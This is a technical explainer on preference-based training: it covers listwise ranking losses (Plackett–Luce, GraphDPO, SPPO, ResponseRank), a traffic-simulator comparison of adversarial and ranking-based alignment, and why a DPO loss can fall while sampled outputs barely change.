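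## How is a ranking of the model's own responses turned into training?

Adversarial training gives A and B the same label, whereas ranking methods compare the model's samples with one another. The full procedure is a loop:

1. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Grade them, or put them in order.
3. Turn the grades into a loss.
4. Update the model and sample again.

Some developers go through these steps only once, on a fixed set of responses that may not come from the model being trained. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) trained base models on lists of five responses that five other models had written.

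Suppose the moon example has a third sample, C, containing only the statement that the effect is an illusion, and a judge ranks A first, C second and B last.

### Where the grades come from

People can rank responses directly, as InstructGPT's labelers did, but they often see no difference between them. In MultiPref, a public set of human comparisons used in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), about 26% of judgements were ties.

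A reward model is faster and gives every response a numerical score. Haldar and colleagues graded their lists with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so these scores may not be comparable across prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a reward model trained to compare poems with poems and code with code has no basis for comparing a poem with a program.

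A stronger language model can also do the grading. In *Direct Alignment of Language Models via Quality-Aware Self-Refinement*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe earlier work in which GPT-4 scored responses to select training pairs. They object that developers don't always have a strong enough judge. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answers, but it often gives only a pass or a fail. Where a demonstration exists, developers can score each sample without a judge by measuring its distance from the demonstration, for example with optimal-transport distance.

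Researchers tend to remove close comparisons from the data, whatever grader they use. Haldar and colleagues kept only lists whose neighbouring scores were well apart, and Kaufmann and colleagues discarded ties. Both choices make the labels more reliable, but they remove many of the cases where one response is only slightly better than another.

### Splitting the ranking into pairs

The simplest way to use a ranking is to split it into pairs and train on them with DPO. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so five responses give ten pairs and ten give 45. In each pair, the higher-ranked response is treated as the preferred one.

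Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, object that the number of pairs grows with the square of K, the number of responses, and that splitting a ranking into pairs discards transitivity (if A beats C and C beats B, then A beats B). The extra pairs do add computation when each is a separate training example, but code that handles a prompt's pairs together needs only K likelihoods. The objection about transitivity seems too strong if developers keep all the pairs, since those pairs determine the full order.

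Splitting a ranking into pairs loses the fact that all the verdicts came from one judgement. Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that a judge perceives each response's reward plus some random noise. When a judge ranks A, B and C together, a single noisy impression of A affects both of A's comparisons. Treating the pairs as independent assumes a fresh impression for each comparison, which allows results that no ranking could contain. If the rewards of A, C and B are 2, 1 and 0, three independent Bradley–Terry verdicts form a circle (such as A beats C, C beats B, B beats A) about 13% of the time.

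To save computation, training can use only one pair, the best response and the worst. In the example, this leaves out the comparison between A and C, the finest distinction the judge made at the top of the list.

### The probability of the whole order

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to complete rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best response from the full list, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Writing $y_{(i)}$ for the response in place $i$,

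$$P(y_{(1)} \succ \dots \succ y_{(K)}) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(y_{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(y_{(j)})}}.$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the judge picks A first with probability

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0} = \frac{7.389}{11.107} = 0.665,$$

and then picks C over B with probability $e^1/(e^1+e^0) = 0.731$. The correct order therefore has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. A judge would swap A and C 21.6% of the time, swap C and B 17.9% of the time, and reverse the whole order 2.4% of the time.

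To train a language model on this, developers replace $r$ with the implicit reward and minimise the negative logarithm of the probability. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out how $\log Z(x)$ cancels at every choice in the series, as it does with pairs. Rafailov and colleagues had already given this extension alongside DPO for pairs. According to *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), the loss is ListMLE, which dates from 2008.

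The losses push on the three responses differently. At the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero, a small step would push them as follows (positive numbers mean up):

| Loss | A (best) | C (middle) | B (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst only | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| All three pairs | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Plackett–Luce | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |

The overall size of the numbers matters little, because the learning rate can compensate for it. C has a zero in the top row because the loss doesn't include C. With all three pairs, the comparison with A pushes C down and the comparison with B pushes it up by the same amount. If C's implicit reward later rose above A's, the pair of A and C would push it back down, but training only on the best and worst responses would not correct this.

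Kaufmann and colleagues cite a result that fitting Bradley–Terry to every pair in a ranking targets the same parameters as fitting Plackett–Luce to the ranking, so the two methods should give the same result with enough rankings. Haldar and colleagues argue that fitting to pairs uses the data less efficiently because it ignores what the comparisons within a ranking have in common. So if Plackett–Luce has an advantage over using all the pairs, it should be that it needs fewer rankings.

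### Listwise training in practice

PRO and LiPO were early attempts to train language models on whole lists of ranked responses. PRO used the Plackett–Luce loss, while LiPO tried a broader range of losses from learning to rank, a field whose methods are used in search engines. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes one of these losses, which weights each pair of responses by its contribution to a ranking metric. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) has since used the Plackett–Luce form of DPO for models that match text to video.

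Liu and colleagues point out that these methods need a strict order, which is a problem when responses tie. Suppose a checker passes A and C and fails B. A strict list has to put either A or C first, and training then pushes the other one down relative to it for no reason. Their method, GraphDPO, compares each response only with those that are strictly worse:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i} + \sum_{j \text{ worse than } i} e^{\hat r_j}},$$

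averaged over the responses that beat at least one other. Here A and C would each face B but never each other. With no ties, this is the Plackett–Luce loss divided by K−1. Liu and colleagues report that GraphDPO outperformed both pairwise DPO and listwise methods on two mathematics benchmarks and one of programming. Those tasks mostly have right and wrong answers, so the result says more about handling ties than about ordering responses of gradually differing quality.

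Haldar and colleagues' method, f-RPO, keeps the strict order but gives more weight to pairs that are further apart in it. For three responses ranked A, C, B, the weights are 44% for A against B, 33% for C against B and 22% for A against C, so the choice between the two best responses gets the least weight. They report that two versions of f-RPO beat both the Plackett–Luce form of DPO and another ranking method on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Since all of these methods learn from rankings, the comparison doesn't show whether lists work better than pairs.

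The case for using ranked lists rather than pairs is therefore plausible but not very strong. The favourable results come from researchers proposing their own new losses, and the theory predicts an efficiency gain that could be small when rankings are plentiful.

### Order and strength

A full ranking, like a single comparison, leaves out the strength of the preferences. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same ranking as scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, though the top two responses are nearly equal in the second case. Keeping only the best and worst responses from a graded list also loses this information. Lists scored 9, 6 and 2 and 9, 8.9 and 8.8 each yield one preferred and one unpreferred response, and DPO starts with the same weight on both pairs. Yu and colleagues make this objection to both RLHF and DPO, which can train the model to strongly favor the preferred response even when it is barely better.

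The strength of a preference matters even when the aim is only to find the best response, partly because choices can involve risk. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of an AI system choosing between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. The right choice depends on how much better the good outcome is than the mediocre one, and how much worse the catastrophe is. The RLHF objective also depends on the size of differences in reward, because it averages rewards over the model's samples and weighs them against the KL penalty.

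Knowing how strongly a judge prefers one response to another also helps a reward model generalise. If a judge strongly prefers A to B and only slightly prefers A to C, then C must be better than B, even though nobody compared them.

### Margins and weights

The most direct way to use strength is to subtract an offset $\Delta$ inside the loss, larger for pairs that are further apart:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \Delta\big).$$

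Meta trained its Llama 2 reward model with a margin of this kind, based on how strongly annotators preferred the winner. DPO with an offset applies a margin to the language model itself and uses a score function to set its size.

If A scores 2 points higher than B, then $\Delta$ is 2 and the weighting factor at margin $m$ is $1/(1+e^{m-2})$. It starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5 and falls to 0.5 only when the margin reaches 2. At a margin of 5 it is 0.047, about seven times what it would be without the offset. Pairs with a wide score gap therefore affect training for longer and tend to end up further apart. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows past the offset, even for nearly equal responses, so the offset isn't a target.

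A developer can instead multiply a pair's loss by a weight, as f-RPO and LiPO's metric-based loss in effect do. For a single pair, the weight changes how fast the margin grows, but not the margin at which the loss's gradient with respect to the margin falls to half its initial size. The weight mainly affects which pairs the model fits when their updates to the same parameters conflict.

Yu and colleagues tried to estimate $\Delta$ without any grader. Their method begins the prompt with an instruction to give a response that rates 100 out of 100 for usefulness, computes the pair's margin under this longer prompt, and uses a multiple of that margin as the offset. The ordinary margin wouldn't work, because subtracting a fraction of the margin from itself only rescales $\beta$. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to DPO's more often than the reverse. However,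 the method's justification assumes that the model already orders every pair correctly, which is what the training is supposed to teach. This assumption is least likely to hold for close pairs.

### Win rates as targets

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used strength in a different way, with a target that the model can reach. Their method, SPPO, runs the full loop. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes K responses to each prompt, and a small preference model estimates the chance that each would beat each of the others. The average of these chances is the response's win rate $\hat P$. Training then minimises

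$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right],$$

where the constant $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A response that wins half the time should keep its probability.

If A, C and B have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model gives them win rates of 70%, 50% and 30%, counting each response as winning half its contests with itself. At $\eta = 10$, training aims to make A 7.7 times as likely, leave C's probability unchanged and divide B's by 7.7. If A beat each of the others only 55% of the time, training would aim to make A 1.4 times as likely. Because each response has its own target, widening the gap between two responses isn't enough to minimise the loss.

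A win rate is an imperfect measure of quality, though, because it depends on how consistent the judge is as well as how different the responses are. A consistent judge might prefer A to C 99% of the time because of one small error in C, and SPPO would treat that as a strong preference.

Wu and colleagues used SPPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with about 60,000 prompts and a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters. The trained model reached a length-corrected win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers. SPPO also beat repeated rounds of DPO on several other benchmarks. Because SPPO differs from DPO in the form of its loss as well as in its use of win rates, these results don't isolate the benefit of using win rates.

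### ResponseRank

Most preference data contain no scores from which to calculate a gap. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, instead uses traces of strength in how people judged. A quick verdict, or a unanimous one, may mean a strong preference. Such signals are noisy, and one annotator's quick verdict may take as long as another's slow one. ResponseRank therefore uses only the order of the signals, and only among comparisons where that order is likely to mean something:

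1. Divide the comparisons into groups, for example by annotator.
2. Within each group, sort them from the strongest signal to the weakest, so that a verdict reached in 1.2 seconds comes before one that took 2.3.
3. Add an anchor with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom.
4. Train a reward model to make this list likely under Plackett–Luce, with the winner's reward minus the loser's as the score of each comparison.

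This ranking orders whole comparisons instead of individual responses. If the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser in the quick comparison and 1 point above in the slow one, the list has scores of 2, 1 and 0 (the anchor) and a probability of 0.486, as before. The anchor is used to train the model to prefer the winner in each comparison, because a comparison that the model gets backwards has a negative score and falls below the anchor. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss.

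To measure strength separately from order, Kaufmann and colleagues calculated the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps between pairs of items, ignoring which item was ahead. A value of 0 means the reward model has learned nothing about strength, and 1 is ideal. They used simulated judges so that the true gaps would be known, with 50 training comparisons per run and 100 runs. They also gave each group of comparisons its own speed.

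| Simulated judges | Strength, Bradley–Terry | Strength, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Noisy choices and times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion (a psychological model of decisions) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

Bradley–Terry training reached a correlation of about 0.5 from order alone. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this partly to the smoothness of neural networks, which tend to give similar items similar rewards, so that many comparisons together constrain the gaps between rewards. Order-only data therefore contain more information about preference strength than a single pair suggests.

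Misleading strength signals did more harm than having none. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.27. When they put all the comparisons in one group despite the different speeds, it was between 0.33 and 0.42. They describe this ungrouped version in their discussion as slightly better than the baseline, but it scored below Bradley–Terry in all three of their simulations.

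They then trained reward models on MultiPref, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark built from different data. The scores are averages over 30 runs.

| Source of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |
| Annotator's own rating, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
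| Random | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |

With agreement as the signal, ResponseRank matched the final Bradley–Terry score using about 30% fewer comparisons. The gain from annotators' own ratings was too small to distinguish from chance. Response time, for which the method is named, did no better than random order. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because MultiPref's annotators also had to give ratings and justifications, which lengthened the recorded times.

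Some of the three-point gain from agreement may come from having more human judgements. Calculating agreement takes four annotations per comparison, while the Bradley–Terry model trained on one of the four, drawn at random. A fairer comparison would train Bradley–Terry on the share of annotators who chose each response, which also reflects the strength of the preference. Kaufmann and colleagues present agreement as a proof of concept for a good signal and leave testing ResponseRank in full-scale RLHF of a language model to future work.

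## Which did better when both were tried on the same model?

The most direct comparison of the two methods used a traffic simulator with 1 million parameters rather than a text model. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, Tian and Goel (2025) trained one copy of the simulator adversarially on recorded driving and another on rankings of its own output, with the same number of comparisons for each. The copy trained on rankings did better on all three measures, though part of its lead probably came from how they ranked the output.

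### A simulator that predicts motion tokens

Companies that build self-driving cars test them in simulation, so they need simulated road users that behave like real ones. Tian and Goel's model follows MotionLM, an earlier design from the self-driving company Waymo. It receives a map, the state of the traffic lights and one second of past movement, then generates the next eight seconds of movement for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. At each step it assigns every road user one of 169 tokens, each standing for a particular forward and sideways acceleration. Each token depends on earlier ones, so the probability of a whole continuation is the product of its token probabilities, as it is for text.

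In language-model terms, the scene is the prompt and a sampled continuation, or rollout, is the generated sample. The demonstration is the recording of what the road users actually did, so the experts are whoever was on the road. Tian and Goel first trained the model for 1.2 million steps to predict the recorded tokens in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. This amounts to SFT on demonstrations, and it produced the reference model for everything that followed. All rollouts of a scene contain the same number of tokens, so length can't distort comparisons between their likelihoods as it can with text.

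### The realism score

The main measure comes from a public contest run by Waymo. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, so a simulator has to reproduce the range of things people do and not only the most typical one. Scoring starts from 32 rollouts of each scene. For features such as speed or distance to the road edge, it sorts the simulated values into bins and checks how many share a bin with the real value. In the form that Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give, the score is

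$$\text{realism} = \sum_{d} w_d \Big[\prod_{(a,t)\in V} \hat P_{d,a}\big(k^*_{d,a,t}\big)\Big]^{1/|V|}.$$

Here $\hat P_{d,a}(k)$ is the share of road user $a$'s simulated values of feature $d$ that fall in bin $k$, and $k^*_{d,a,t}$ is the bin that contains the real value at time $t$. $V$ is the set of all pairs of road user and time. The bracket is a geometric mean, so a few real events that the simulator almost never produces can lower the score a lot. The weights $w_d$ add up to one, and a higher score is better.

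Scores fall within a fairly narrow range. SUMO, a rule-based simulator, scores 0.653 on the 2024 version of the metric, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Tian and Goel's reference model started at 0.721, and the best of the larger models they list, SMART with 102 million parameters, scores 0.761.

Their second measure is displacement error, the average distance in metres between the recorded paths and those in the closest rollout, so lower is better. It is cruder than realism because a simulated driver who safely does something different from the real one still adds to the error.

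### Ranking rollouts by their distance from real driving

Having people rank the rollouts would have been possible but slow. Tian and Goel asked five participants to rank 500 pairs of simulations by how realistic they looked. A pair took 0.7 seconds on average when the scene had one road user, and 42.1 seconds when it had 80. From this they estimate that one annotator would need about 633 days to label their training data. The dataset has about 487,000 training scenes (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025, *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*). If Tian and Goel used all of them, with 16 comparisons each, 633 days of nonstop work allows about seven seconds per comparison. At that pace, an annotator working eight hours a day would need about 1,900 days.

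Their method, DPA-OMF (direct preference alignment from occupancy measure matching feedback), gets its rankings from the recordings instead:

1. Sample 64 rollouts of each training scene from the reference model.
2. Measure how far each rollout is from the recorded driving.
3. Pair the 16 closest rollouts with the 16 farthest, treating the closer one in each pair as preferred.
4. Train the model on these 16 comparisons.

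The distance in the second step depends on five features of each road user at each moment: whether it has collided, its distance from the road boundary, its clearance from the nearest other road user, its control effort (how hard it accelerates, brakes or steers) and its speed. Tian and Goel weighted these features 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1, in that order. A road user's occupancy measure is the collection of feature values it passes through in eight seconds.

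To compare a simulated collection with the real one, they used optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. The distance is

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\mu}\;\sum_{t,\,t'} \mu_{t,t'}\; c\big(\phi^{i}_{t},\,\psi^{i}_{t'}\big),$$

where $\phi^i_t$ is the list of features of road user $i$ at time $t$ in the rollout and $\psi^i_{t'}$ is the same list at time $t'$ in the recording. The cost $c$ is the weighted difference between the two lists. The plan $\mu$ determines how much of each simulated moment to match with each real one, and it has to use up every moment on both sides.

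This differs from comparing the two step by step, and a made-up example that uses only speed shows why. A real driver slows down for a moment, one simulated driver does so one step late, and another never slows down.

| | Speeds over four steps | Average step-by-step difference | Transport distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real driver | 10, 4, 10, 10 | | |
| Slows one step late | 10, 10, 4, 10 | 3.0 | 0 |
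| Never slows | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A step-by-step comparison gives a better score to the driver who never slows. Optimal transport gives a better score to the one who slows late, because it can match the two slow moments. But it ignores the order of events, so a car that brakes just after a pedestrian crossing has the same speed data as one that brakes just before it. Only the collision and clearance features could distinguish them.

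Before any alignment training, Tian and Goel checked whether transport distance tracked realism. They sampled 128 rollouts per scene, sorted them from closest to farthest, and measured the realism of each block of 32 neighbours. They then repeated this with the rollouts sorted by displacement. Realism improved as displacement fell, but only up to a point, while transport distance tracked realism over a wider range.

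The training loss has the same form as DPO's, except that it can give later tokens less weight than earlier ones. The adversarial arm compared the recording, always as the preferred response, with each of 16 rollouts from the reference model, so both arms had 16 comparisons per scene.

### The results

| | Ranking accuracy | Realism | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | not reported | 0.721 | 1.398 |
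| Adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.720 | 1.539 |
| DPA-OMF | 0.84 | 0.739 | 1.413 |

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher likelihood to the rollout closer to the real driving. The adversarially trained copy's accuracy was barely above chance. Its realism was essentially the same as before training, and its displacement error was 10% higher. DPA-OMF closed nearly half of the realism gap between the small reference model and SMART, but its displacement error rose by about 1%.

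Tian and Goel report one score for each method, without margins of error. Ahmadi and colleagues estimated a standard error of about 0.0003 for a different simulator's realism score on the full validation set. If the error here was similar, DPA-OMF's gain of 0.018 is much too large to come from the choice of test scenes, while the adversarial copy's loss of 0.001 could be mostly due to rounding. Neither difference accounts for how much the results would vary if Tian and Goel repeated the training.

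They also tracked the likelihoods of recordings and rollouts during training. In the adversarial arm, the recordings were much likelier than the rollouts from the start, which they attribute to pretraining on the same recordings, and became likelier still. The likelihoods of the closer and farther rollouts hardly changed, which probably explains the accuracy of 0.52. The trained copy would order the rollouts about as the reference model had, and the reference model's accuracy was presumably close to one half too. With DPA-OMF, the closer rollouts became likelier and the farther ones less likely.

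The sub-scores behind the realism figures are less reliable. Tian and Goel's results give DPA-OMF and Trajeglish, a simulator with 35 million parameters, the same three sub-scores (0.415 for movement, 0.786 for interaction and 0.867 for keeping to the map) but different totals, 0.739 and 0.721. The published conference version repeats these numbers. Under the weights Pei and colleagues list for the 2025 version of the metric, the sub-scores give a total of 0.740. This fits DPA-OMF but not Trajeglish, so the copying error is probably in the Trajeglish row. Ahmadi and colleagues also list slightly different sub-scores for Trajeglish and a total of 0.741, although they used the later version of the metric and assumed that older models never ran a red light. DPA-OMF's total is therefore usable, but its apparent win over Trajeglish, which is 35 times its size, is doubtful.

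### Was it the ranking or the distance?

DPA-OMF combines a way of grading rollouts with a way of training on the grades, and either could be responsible for the gain. Tian and Goel varied both. For grading, they also tried plain displacement from the recorded path. For training, they also tried fine-tuning the model to imitate the 32 best rollouts, with no unpreferred examples. The table gives the realism of each combination. The model scored 0.721 before training.

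| How they graded the rollouts | Imitating the best rollouts | Training on ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0.715 | 0.714 |
| Transport distance | 0.723 | 0.739 |

Only combining the transport distance with ranked pairs made much difference. Imitating the best rollouts also raised the likelihood of the farther rollouts, which may explain why it did so little. Tian and Goel suggest that this happened because both groups come from the same model, and conclude that training needs explicit negative examples. That seems likely, but the test favored DPA-OMF. If the 32 best came from the same 64 rollouts, they were just the better half, whereas DPA-OMF's preferred examples were the best quarter. Imitating only the best rollout of each scene might have worked better.

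Training on pairs ranked by displacement reduced displacement error to 1.379, the lowest of any version of the model, but realism fell to 0.714, below the adversarial copy's 0.720. Ranking the model's own samples was therefore not enough to beat adversarial training on realism; the criterion used to rank them also mattered.

Ahmadi and colleagues found that displacement was an equally poor guide with a larger simulator and a different training method. They used reinforcement learning to reward rollouts for staying close to the recorded path, and realism went from 0.7804 to 0.7801. They note that once a simulated car has diverged from the real one, returning abruptly to the recorded path may not be the most realistic behavior.

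Tian and Goel also ranked rollouts by one kind of feature at a time:

| Features in the distance | Realism | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions only | 0.724 | 1.527 |
| Progress only | 0.710 | 1.483 |
| Comfort only | 0.705 | 1.581 |
| All five features | 0.739 | 1.413 |

Ranking by collisions alone gave a small gain over the reference model. Tian and Goel guess that the model already drove reasonably well but took little account of collisions. When ranking used progress or comfort alone, the model collided more often and its realism fell below the adversarial copy's. Most of the gain from ranking therefore depended on choosing a good set of features, which Tian and Goel did by hand, drawing on earlier work in autonomous driving.

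### Too few rankings made the model worse

DPA-OMF also needed many comparisons. When Tian and Goel trained on only a few rankings per scene, the simulator became less realistic than the reference model. It improved only as they added more rankings, up to the 16 per scene used in the main experiment.

They explain the damage as over-optimisation, in which a model fits an incomplete measure so closely that it gets worse at what the measure stands for. To test this, they measured each model's drift from the reference model using KL divergence. With an average of half a ranking per scene, the model got worse as it drifted. With more rankings, the same amount of drift made the model more realistic, though further drift eventually made it less so. More rankings therefore seem to help by changing the direction of the drift, not just its size.

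If Tian and Goel used the whole dataset, half a ranking per scene would still be about 240,000 comparisons, several times as many as in many datasets of human preferences about text. That number probably doesn't apply to text, since a comparison between two scenes with dozens of road users doesn't show which of them made one scene better. But for this simulator, a modest number of rankings would have been worse than none. Tian and Goel didn't report how the adversarial arm behaved with fewer comparisons, so their results don't show which method does less harm when data are scarce.

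The rankings needed no human labour, but they did take computing time. Tian and Goel put the computation for alignment at 16% of that for pretraining, which is about the ratio of 200,000 training steps to 1.2 million. That ratio appears to leave out sampling the rollouts, which would number about 31 million for the full dataset, and solving a transport problem for every road user in each one. Ahmadi and colleagues call the method sample-inefficient because it uses only half of the rollouts it generates.

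### How fair was the comparison?

DPA-OMF ranked rollouts more accurately than the adversarial copy, 0.84 against 0.52, but the test favored it. The transport distance determined which rollout counted as better in the test, and it had also produced the labels used to train DPA-OMF. The adversarial copy was not trained on those labels, so DPA-OMF's higher score mainly shows that its training worked.

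The adversarial copy's accuracy of 0.52 is more informative. Both copies learned from the same recordings, and the labels measured only closeness to those recordings. If learning to favour the recordings had also taught the model to favour rollouts that resemble them, its accuracy should have been clearly above one half. The test pairs were probably not hard, either. In training, DPA-OMF compared the closest quarter of rollouts with the farthest quarter and left out the middle half. If the test pairs were chosen the same way, the adversarial copy failed to make even broad distinctions, and we can't tell from the 0.84 whether DPA-OMF can distinguish a good rollout from a slightly better one.

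Realism is a more independent test because it measures how likely the real driving is given all the rollouts, rather than how close any one rollout is to it. But Tian and Goel note that their features also appear in the realism metric. The weighting is similar too. Collisions and leaving the road each count for a quarter of the score in the 2025 weights listed by Pei and colleagues, and Tian and Goel gave collisions and distance from the road boundary the largest weights in their distance measure. DPA-OMF therefore had expert advice about what to look for, much of which matched the test.

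The adversarial copy had only the recordings to learn from and had to infer what made them better. It may have inferred the wrong thing, since a separate discriminator that Tian and Goel trained to recognise real driving relied heavily on how smooth the movements were. The comparison would have been fairer if the adversarial copy had had access to the same five features. Damani and colleagues did something similar with text by reducing each response to its relevant features before passing it to their discriminator.

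The adversarial arm also seems to have been a simple version of the method. Tian and Goel describe sampling its unpreferred rollouts from the reference model, which suggests one round of training, without the fresh samples that SPIN draws each round. It is hard to know how much this mattered. The first round of SPIN gave the largest gain in Chen and colleagues' experiment with a text model, so a single round that achieves nothing is still a poor result. But the adversarial arm had no separate discriminator, so the experiment doesn't test methods such as GAIL or RARO. Both arms used the same number of comparisons, but DPA-OMF could pick its examples from 64 rollouts per scene, while the adversarial arm had 16 unselected ones.

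Neither arm used human preferences, since both used the recordings as the standard for good driving. This makes the comparison cleaner in one way, because neither had an extra source of labels. But Tian and Goel acknowledge that people wouldn't always prefer a rollout with a smaller distance. They could have checked how often the distance agreed with the 500 human rankings from their timing study, but they report only how long those rankings took.

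### Results from larger simulators

One million parameters is tiny even for a traffic simulator. Tian and Goel expected DPA-OMF to significantly improve larger and better models, but they didn't test this, and later work on SMART only partly supports it.

Pei and colleagues applied DPO to a 7-million-parameter version of SMART after supervised fine-tuning. Realism fell from 0.7734 to 0.7682, and displacement error rose from 1.398 to 1.547. They suggest that DPO's reliance on sampled rollouts can pull the model towards mediocre behaviour. The size of the fall in realism is uncertain because they tested on 2% of the validation scenes, where the standard error would be about 0.002, going by Ahmadi and colleagues' figure. They also may not have tuned DPO much, since it was a baseline for their own method, which reached 0.7740. Still, a better starting model and a standard way of learning from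 preferences did not produce the improvement that Tian and Goel predicted.

Ahmadi and colleagues had more success with a 7-million-parameter SMART by grading its rollouts against one another in a different way. They removed each rollout from its group and recalculated the group's realism. A rollout received a positive reward if the group scored lower than average without it, and reinforcement learning then made similar rollouts more likely. Unlike DPA-OMF, this method grades fresh samples as the model changes. Realism on the validation set rose from 0.7804 to 0.7830, which is well outside the standard error but only about a seventh of DPA-OMF's gain on the small model. They also trained directly on the test metric, so some gain was to be expected. Neither team ran adversarial training on the same model, so Tian and Goel's comparison has not been replicated at a larger size.

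Traffic also suits automatic ranking, because a program can calculate whether a car has left the road and engineers broadly agree that it shouldn't. For the moon question, a useful measure of distance from E would need to include features such as whether an answer makes a false claim, and a judge would have to check those. Without such features, a developer could measure how closely an answer's wording matches E's. That would be roughly the text equivalent of ranking by displacement, which made the traffic simulator less realistic.

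## Why can the training loss fall while the generated samples barely change?

When Tian and Goel trained their traffic simulator adversarially, the recordings became more likely, but the likelihoods of the simulator's own rollouts stayed about the same. The same can happen with a text model. Its loss depends on the gap between a demonstration and a generated sample, so the loss can fall because the demonstration becomes more likely, even if the samples, which are all that users see, barely change. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee of how much a fall in the loss raises the expected reward. SPIN's loss has the same form, so it also lacks this guarantee.

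### Three responses in a softmax

Suppose the model can give only three answers to the moon question: E, A and B. It computes a number for each, the logit $z$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}}.$$

The model starts at 10% for E, 30% for A and 60% for B. An adversarial step trains on E against A and E against B. Suppose it adds 1 to E's logit and subtracts 0.5 from each of the others. That multiplies E's share by 2.72 and the other two by 0.61, giving 0.272, 0.182 and 0.364. Dividing each by their sum, 0.818, gives the new probabilities. A ranking step trains on A against B and, say, adds 1 to A's logit and subtracts 1 from B's.

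| | E | A | B | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 to 2 |
| After the adversarial step | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 1 to 2 |
| After the ranking step | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 3.7 to 1 |

The adversarial step helps the user here, since the false answer becomes less common and the expert answer more common. But when the model doesn't give E, it is as likely as before to give B instead of A. The ranking step changes that likelihood, and E becomes slightly less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to one.

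The gradient shows why the ratio stays put. Averaged over the two adversarial pairs, training moves the logits in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_E} = \frac{\beta}{2}(w_A + w_B), \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_A} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,w_A, \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_B} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,w_B,$$

where $w_A$ is DPO's weighting factor for the pair of E and A, and $w_B$ the factor for the pair of E and B. No term compares A with B. Both factors start at one half, so A and B fall by the same amount, their margins stay equal, and the ratio never changes. If something else moved A ahead of B, the loss would even work against it: A's margin would be smaller, $w_A$ would be larger, and training would push A down harder until the old ratio returned.

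This exact result requires A and B to be the unpreferred response equally often. In SPIN they wouldn't be, because the samples come from the model, which writes B twice as often as A. With the same push on E, A's logit would fall by 1/3 and B's by 2/3, and the probabilities would become 0.34 for E, 0.27 for A and 0.39 for B. The ratio of A to B would improve from 1:2 to about 1:1.4, but not because the training detects that A is better. If the model had started out writing A more often, the same training would have favoured B.

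### A demonstration the model almost never writes

Now suppose E starts with a probability of one in a trillion, and A and B share the rest in a ratio of one to two. A much larger adversarial update adds 10 to E's logit and subtracts 5 from each of the others, widening the gap between E and both A and B by 15. E's odds grow by a factor of $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, so the model now generates E about three times in a million samples. A and B stay at about one third and two thirds because the update shrinks both of their unnormalised weights by a factor of $e^5$, and normalisation cancels this shared decrease.

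Meanwhile, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.201 and the weighting factor from 0.5 to 0.18, because a gap of 15 at $\beta = 0.1$ gives a margin of 1.5. A developer who watched only the loss would think training was going well.

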